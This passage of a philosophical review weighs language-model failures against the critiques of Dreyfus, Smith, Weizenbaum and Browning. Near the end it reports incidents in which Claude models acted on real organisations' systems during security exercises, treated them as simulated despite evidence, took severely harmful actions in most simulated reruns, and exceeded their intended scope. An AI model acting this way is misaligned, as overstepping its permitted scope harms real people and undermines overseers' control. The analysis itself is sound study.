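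Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They describe a study in which people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Models can also do worse when asked which of two sentences is grammatical than when researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to each sentence. Answering the question also requires the skill of reporting a judgment about grammar.

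The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf add too little computation before the answer and interference from a competing mechanism as causes of misleading failures. For instance, a small network that has learned a general method for a type of addition may still give wrong answers because sums it memorised earlier interfere. They also object to dismissing a method because people don't use it. In their view, competence depends on how general and flexible the method is.

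Critics can also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", and his paper *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it can distort comparisons between people and neural networks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of demanding almost perfect grammar from a network while overlooking people's mistakes.

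These arguments could excuse any failure if nothing limited what counts as an unfair condition. Examples in a prompt, for instance, may teach the task as well as explain it. Millière and Rathkopf offer a useful restriction, which is that a cause is external to a competence only if it lies in parts of the system that don't normally produce the competence's successes. Losing track of the discs in a very long answer may qualify. The reversal curse mostly doesn't, because the same one-way association makes a model succeed in the direction it learned and fail in reverse.

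A fair comparison can confirm a difference between people and machines as well as remove one, though the example here comes from specialised image networks of the 2010s. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine such networks were at or near chance in judging whether two simple shapes were the same. People learned one version of the task from six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The test conditions are unlikely to explain the gap, because the pictures were simple and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Ducklings can also learn to tell "same" from "different".

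### Telling a slip from a lack of understanding

Human errors also differ from many machine errors in that people often notice them soon afterward. Most people who answer "two" see their mistake as soon as someone mentions Noah, and they are more careful with the next question of that kind. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals* describes people who accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" as a good sentence and are then surprised that they can't say what it means. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 5 + 8 = 13 and gave 13 as the correction in the same reply, an error with no obvious human counterpart.

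This suggests testing whether a system corrects its errors when it gets more time or a neutral request to check its work. The request should follow right answers as well as wrong ones, because a model that changes every answer when asked to check would otherwise seem to recover from all its errors.

The evidence for models is mixed. Thinking nearly closed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions, and models that had gone along with impossible requests usually recognised the impossibility when asked about it separately. But most models from early 2024 could not find their errors in the problem about Alice's brother when encouraged to look, and in the study by Ma, Xie and colleagues, o1-preview kept solving the original problems even though it could think first. The human evidence is also less clear than it seems, because the slower people who did better on Wason's cards may have been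 more able or more careful to begin with.

Someone who understands a problem should usually be able to solve it in more than one format. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that in earlier data GPT-4 picked the better of two analogous stories 16 times out of 18 when it came first and 11 out of 18 when it came second. Their own tests confirmed that order affected GPT-4 but not people. Format can also hide an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may fail a test of whether it can track someone's false belief because it can't answer in the required form, even though the probabilities it gives to different endings of the story show that it can track the belief.

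Inconsistency alone can't prove a lack of understanding, since people who fail a logic problem about letters and numbers can solve the same problem when it is about beer and soda. Inconsistency is stronger evidence when both versions are equally familiar and clear. That is why it matters that the accuracy losses from irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems almost disappeared once an audit removed the ambiguous cases.

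The most demanding test is whether a correction generalises. The experimenter explains a mistake, then gives new problems that require the same insight but have different answers. A person who has understood the trick in the Moses question should also notice a question that puts the wrong explorer on a famous voyage. On the simplest logic task in the study by Lampinen and colleagues, a few examples changed one model's answers from strongly biased to nearly perfect. On the harder tasks, examples helped only a little and did not remove the effect of content. After seeing eight solved problems with irrelevant clauses, Llama3-8B still failed to ignore such a clause in the next problem, and KataGo kept losing to new versions of the ring attack after training on many old ones.

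Part of this difference comes from how people use language models. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so a correction lasts only while it remains in the context, whereas a person can remember it the next day. An experimenter can allow for this by keeping the correction in the context while testing the model on new problems. Most of the experiments closest to this used small or older models, so their results are weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

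## What the failures share and which critic they support

The seven groups of failures have different causes, and newer models have reduced some of them much more than others.

| What the researchers changed | Best explanation | Effect of thinking and newer models | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which they asked for a fact | Training strengthens only the direction it practises | Thinking nearly closes the gap for facts in ordinary text | Newly taught facts still fail in reverse without thinking |
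| Names, numbers or an added clause in school mathematics | Harder sums, ambiguous clauses, and wrong plans in weaker models | Strong models lose little | Some recent models still accept impossible premises |
| One detail of a familiar puzzle or everyday question | Recall of the original, or a condition given too little weight | Reasoning models do better, but errors persisted in early 2026 | Models mention a condition and then ignore it |
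| Number of steps | Small errors that add up, and sometimes poor planning | Newer models manage longer tasks | Accuracy still falls with length |
| How common the task is in training | Methods that cover only part of the task | The gap shrank greatly in an early reasoning model | Small gaps on hard versions |
| Input chosen or searched for to cause failure | Local weak points | Thinking helps with irrelevant text, but no defence held in Go | New variants of old attacks |
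| Wording or layout of easy questions, asked repeatedly | Mostly misread pictures, concentrated in weak spots | Thinking helps more with text than with pictures | The best model fails about 8 percent of families at least once |

In most of these groups, some models had what they needed for the right answer but didn't use it. GPT-5 had encoded facts that it could not recall. Llama-3.3-70B did the arithmetic correctly after choosing the wrong plan. GLM-5.1 often wrote that a request was impossible and then went along with it, and the taxi model had an accurate map but lost track of the taxi.

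A few failures don't fit this description. KataGo seems to lack a general grasp of rings. A model that cannot reverse a newly taught fact probably has no association in the reverse direction, and one that misreads a picture may never have had the information it needed.

Small changes to questions also lower models' scores on professional exams. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) describes a test of 60 language models on 1,171 questions from certification exams for software testers. Even the best models lost accuracy when the researchers altered the questions. But some questions that every model had failed did not contain enough information to determine the answer, so those failures are not evidence against the models.

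### Where Dreyfus was right about relevance

Of the three critics' arguments, these tests most directly address Dreyfus's claim that a program cannot work out for itself what matters in a situation.

The measurements on the car wash question best support Dreyfus, who held that the situation determines what each fact means. In the immediate answers of the seven models that Li and colleagues measured, distance had much the same effect as it did when the question was about a trip to a coffee shop, although it should not have mattered for the car wash.

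Dreyfus also predicted that storing more facts would not help much, because a program must still pick out and use the right one. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family had encoded far more facts than smaller ones, but the share of facts they had encoded and could not recall grew to about a third.

*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) compared people and models on English tests and found that models more often fixated on a noticeable but irrelevant cue. People tended to reread, check their answers and change their approach partway through, while models corrected themselves less often.

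Other results count against Dreyfus. GPT-4o performed almost as well when truly irrelevant clauses were added. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters on the pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit changes what matters. Dreyfus thought programs had no prospect of success at tasks where the situation is essential but not explicit, and these questions are close to what he had in mind.

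Many of the failures also occurred on tasks where he expected programs to do well. Language models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, sliding tiles and shift ciphers, which are formal tasks that ordinary programs solve easily. Nobody has to work out what is relevant in these tasks, so the failures don't support a theory about relevance.

Dreyfus believed that people become skilled by leaving explicit rules behind, so it is a further difficulty for his view that language models often improve when they reason explicitly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, usually got the car wash question right when told to set out the situation and task first, although the same instructions did not work reliably inside long prompts.

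Dreyfus's 1992 worry that a network might generalise in ways no person would has held up better than his 1972 forecast. Bhatia's network solved scrambled puzzles but failed when the puzzle was one move from finished, and KataGo beat champions while misjudging rings that amateurs can judge. Dreyfus thought the remedy must include human needs and something of the human body. None of these experiments tests that, but later language models improved without either.

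### Whether a trained network follows rules

Dreyfus's 1972 regress argument depends on rules about situations, each of which needs another rule to determine when it applies. A language model is still a program that follows rules, and each step of its arithmetic is exact, but its rules are for adding and multiplying numbers. None of them is about knives or kitchens, so the fact that the model follows rules does not seem enough to defend the argument.

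A transformer selects relevant information differently, through a mechanism called attention. In simplified form, the network calculates a weight aᵢⱼ for how much token *j* should affect token *i*. The weights for each token *i* add up to 1. It then replaces its representation xᵢ of that token with

xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ v(xⱼ),

where v extracts information from token *j*. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". The network calculates the weights from the text itself, using numbers that training has adjusted, and it does this again at each layer. It doesn't need to identify the context before it can start, and it stops after a fixed number of layers. There is no regress, although nothing guarantees that the network will give the most weight to the right things.

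Learned pattern matching is therefore not the rule-based calculation that Dreyfus attacked, so his in-principle argument does not apply to it. How well a particular network judges relevance is a question for experiments.

Weizenbaum's objection applies more easily to language models, because it concerned the basis on which a machine would decide a legal case or treat a patient. Learning from text does not give a machine a human life, so he would have objected to a trained network for the same reason.

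### The charge of shallow pattern matching

The claim that language models only match patterns can mean several things. In its simplest version, a model looks up stored answers. Millière and Buckner compare this to the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment, in which a machine converses by searching an enormous table of all possible exchanges. Language models do memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they also produce text that was not in their training data.

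A more careful sceptic holds that models interpolate, meaning that they handle cases similar enough to their training examples but are unreliable elsewhere. Brittleness is the main evidence for this view. Millière and Buckner take the view seriously, but they reject a common argument for it, which they call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to infer that, because developers trained a model to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. Later stages of training reward other things, and describing what training rewards does not fully describe what the trained network does.

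They suggest looking at the computation itself. A network that produces "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" may rely on an association with those words, whereas a general rule of inference works whatever the words are about. In one study they describe, researchers trained a transformer to trace variables through short programs. If a program sets *a* to 5 and then *b* to *a*, the network has to work out that *b* is 5. It began with shallow shortcuts but eventually learned a general method that did not depend on particular names or values. The study shows that a transformer can learn such a method from examples, but not how often a large language model uses one.

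Millière and Buckner also caution that a model's written steps can be invalid even when its answer is right, and that some models did better after training on steps that made no sense. So when thinking removes a failure, the improvement may come partly from the extra computation and not from the written steps. They conclude that whether models reason depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Some philosophers require a reasoner to take its premises as supporting its conclusion, which is much harder to establish than that it uses a general procedure.

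### Proofs that nobody had written

The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge. In June, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems (Howlett 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). Kelly and colleagues mention two newer results at the start of their November paper on elementary failures. One is formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The other is a formalization in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

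A system cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has written, even if it retrieves the methods the proof uses. A computer program can check both of these results line by line, so an argument that merely looks like a proof would not pass.

Such a checker also limits what the proofs show about reliability. A system with a proof checker can discard any number of bad attempts and needs only one success, just as an adversary with thousands of attempts needs to find only one failure. The proofs are therefore evidence of the most these systems can do, while the repeated easy questions measure how consistently they do much simpler things. A system can do very well on one measure and less well on the other.

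Dreyfus expected programs to have only partial success with harder proofs, and the new proofs count against that forecast. They matter less to his claim about everyday situations, because a mathematical problem comes with its terms already stated.

### A different kind of understanding

Melanie Mitchell and the complexity scientist David Krakauer described the wider disagreement before any of these proofs existed, in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023). They cite a 2022 survey in which 51 percent of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some nontrivial sense.

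Their example of a misleading success is BERT, which came close to human performance on a test of arguments. BERT had to choose which of two statements fitted an argument, such as "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Researchers then found that words like "not" helped predict the correct choice. When they removed this clue from the test, BERT did no better than guessing.

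Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as based on compact causal models that people can build from little data. They compare it to astronomy's progress from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity. They also ask whether correlations on a large enough scale could amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding. If those correlations gave superhuman predictions, it might no longer make sense to call them shortcuts. Their possible examples include AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

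The later experiments on planetary orbits make the contrast between correlations and causal models less sharp. Some of the transformers came to encode the shape of a planet's ellipse, which is a compact and general description of the motion but doesn't give its cause.

Nonhuman understanding could explain some failures, such as those of image classifiers that use patterns people cannot see. It could not explain KataGo's misjudgments of who is winning, which are failures by the system's own standard. Such failures are better evidence of a gap in understanding than failures that only surprise people.

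### Reckoning in Mitchell's account

Mitchell is less open to the idea that machines understand than the questions she raised with Krakauer might suggest. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, she counts gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code and fluent conversation as reckoning. Smith could have classed the proofs of 2026 as reckoning too. Once mathematicians have stated a problem formally, the checker determines whether a proof is correct, so the system that wrote the proof does not have to care whether it is correct.

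This is consistent with Smith's definition, which concerns commitment to the world and not the difficulty of the task, so passing or failing a puzzle does not settle whether he was right. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on easy questions do not show that anything matters to it, and the failures do not show that nothing does, because people who care a great deal about the truth also miss obvious things.

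One part of Smith's view is more closely connected to the results. He thought that recognising objects was itself an achievement of intelligence, one that early AI researchers had taken for granted. Mitchell illustrates the point with a disagreement between Herbert Simon and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Simon held that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognise your mother, while Hofstadter thought it all happened faster than that.

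Humanity's First Exam gives Hofstadter some support, since most of the errors were visual and extra thinking did less to fix them. Systems that can write new mathematics still miscount mugs, though the cause may be poor vision that better image processing will fix.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Smith's account of commitment is easier to apply to a system that acts than to one that answers puzzles. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. They had been told they had no internet access, and they treated their surroundings as a simulation or part of an exercise.

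Claude Mythos 5 saw considerable evidence that the systems were real but kept writing that they were simulated. Anthropic's researchers then gave separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the exercise. The copies were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence, but it did so badly during the task.

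The researchers also restarted the exercise from various points with clearer evidence. Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had noted several times that its next step would work whether or not the system was real.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that a company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise anyway, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and could be reached over the network. This is very close to Smith's example of the swapped USB stick, because Opus 4.7 had a description of its target and acted on something else that fitted the description.

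These are failures of situated judgment by very capable systems. They differ from the problem Dreyfus described, in which a program has no grasp of its context and so cannot tell which facts matter. Mythos 5 had been given a context, and it interpreted nearly everything to fit. Similarly, people in Luchins's experiment kept using a practised method after it had stopped being the best one.

Smith's theory fits the failures better. He required a system to distinguish the world from its own representation of it, and to be bound by what it finds. Mythos 5 could acknowledge that its representation might be wrong and continue anyway.

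The support is limited, though. The testers had told the models something false, and a person who has been told that an alarm is a drill may also ignore signs of a real fire. Anthropic warns against inferring what a model believed from what it wrote, and its study of the model's internal activity weakly suggests that some statements expressed more confidence than that activity indicated. If so, part of the problem was a strong tendency to finish the task rather than a lack of understanding.

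The behaviour also varies between models and can change with training. One research model wrongly concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet and stopped when it realised its mistake, but it usually continued when the researchers reran the exercise. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 percent figure is hard to interpret.

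The configuration error does not explain every case of this kind. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a British government institute deliberately allowed internet access in a separate test. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

### Browning's four conditions

In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jacob Browning of Baruch College draws on Immanuel Kant to set four conditions for knowing what one is talking about. A speaker must be able to reason logically, use true beliefs to pursue goals, grasp a world that exists independently of words, and be a lasting self that takes responsibility for what it says.

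Browning accepts that language models understand in the loose sense of being competent with language. He doubts that they will ever meet all four conditions, although he expects that some other kind of machine could have a mind. He distrusts competent behaviour partly because of research on animals. Desert ants find their way home by retracing the number of steps they took, though their behaviour looks like knowledge of where the nest is. When scientists put ants on stilts at the far end of the trip, the ants took the right number of steps and walked past the nest.

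Some of Browning's evidence about language models is out of date. One favourite example, from 2022, is a model that suggested inflating a couch to get it onto a roof. He also argues that models cannot handle negation consistently or reliably connect a property with the right object. A long formal proof depends on both, since confusing a statement with its opposite or one variable with another will normally make the proof checker reject it. Because the checker can filter out such errors, the proofs don't show that models never make them, but they do make it hard to believe that the systems lack formal competence.

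Current evidence better supports his doubts about the physical world. He says that models struggle to predict what will happen in a video or to play an unfamiliar game, and the newest models' errors with pictures support him. Yang and Wang's mechanics problems provide evidence against him, at least for text, because GPT-6 Astra rejected every problem that described something physically impossible.

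The fourth condition is closest to Smith's view. Browning notes that some models produce text claiming to have read a document they cannot open, or promising a reminder they cannot send. A person who did this regularly would lose the right to be believed. For Browning, making a claim involves committing to stand by it, and a system that makes no such commitment is only producing words.

### Weizenbaum and the tasks machines are given

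Weizenbaum's main argument would stand even if every failure in the table disappeared, because he thought that people should not hand over certain decisions to a machine, however intelligent it was. Mitchell quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who fears machines making decisions that they lack the intelligence to make. More intelligent machines would relieve that fear without answering Weizenbaum's objection. They might even make his objection more pressing, because people have more reason to delegate to a machine that seldom makes mistakes.

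The experiments bear on his remark that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs. DeepSeek-R1's weaknesses on medical questions seemed to differ from the doctors', but people and models both did better on Wason's card task when its content was familiar. Machine errors are thus only partly alien, and neither finding settles whether a court should let a machine pass sentence.

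### What would count against each position

A failure can support a theory only if a success would count against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system without commitment to the world would fail a certain test 60 percent of the time and a committed one 20 percent of the time. A failure then triples the odds that the system lacks commitment. A pass halves those odds, because the uncommitted system passes 40 percent of the time and the committed one 80 percent. So if the simulation incidents support Smith, a model that reliably stopped in such cases would be some evidence against him.

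A system with no body or human needs that judged relevance in new situations as well as people do would damage Dreyfus's view. Testing for this would require unpublished questions, paired so that the same fact matters in one but not in the other. DeepSeek V4 Pro has come close to human performance on a small set. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that the model learned to judge relevance from text written by people with bodies. That may well be true, but the theory would then be about where the ability came from, and would no longer predict that machines will lack it.

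Smith's position is at more risk of becoming untestable. If each new success counts as reckoning because a machine achieved it, no machine's performance could ever count as judgment. His definition does not require this, but he never gave a clear test for whether something matters to a system. Rousse's *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* offers a possible starting point. It describes a unified standpoint from which a subject takes a view of how things are, assesses that view by standards of truth and value, and revises it for reasons. An experimenter could check whether a system does this when revising its view means abandoning its task, and whether it still does so in situations unlike those in its training. Consistent success would not prove that the system cared, but someone who still denied it would need to explain what was missing.

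Browning's condition about responsibility has a similar weakness. He says when a model keeps its promise to send a reminder, the credit belongs mostly to the programmer who added a way to store it. If every working part a developer adds counts as the developer's achievement, no artificial system could meet the condition. Yet he allows that some machine could have a mind, so he needs a way to tell when an added part has become part of the system.

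Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that any test might contain subtle correlations that let a large model score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. On its own, this would mean that no success counts as evidence of understanding, while failures still count against it. They avoid the problem by calling for methods that reveal the mechanism behind an answer. In the work on taxi routes, for example, researchers found an accurate map inside a network that had seemed from its behaviour to have none.

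Weizenbaum's claim about which decisions people should keep is moral, so no test score could refute it. But evidence could bear on some of his reasons. For example, a study of patients treated by machines could test his fear that the patients would come to see themselves as objects.

The view that models only interpolate is testable when its defenders specify in advance which problems are similar to the training examples. Zhao and colleagues could do this for letter strings because they chose the training data themselves. For a new mathematical proof, a defender can always find an earlier argument that resembles each step and call the result interpolation. To make the view testable here, defenders would have to predict which open problems a model cannot solve before it tries them. Outsiders can hardly base this prediction on the training text, because the leading developers do not publish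 it.
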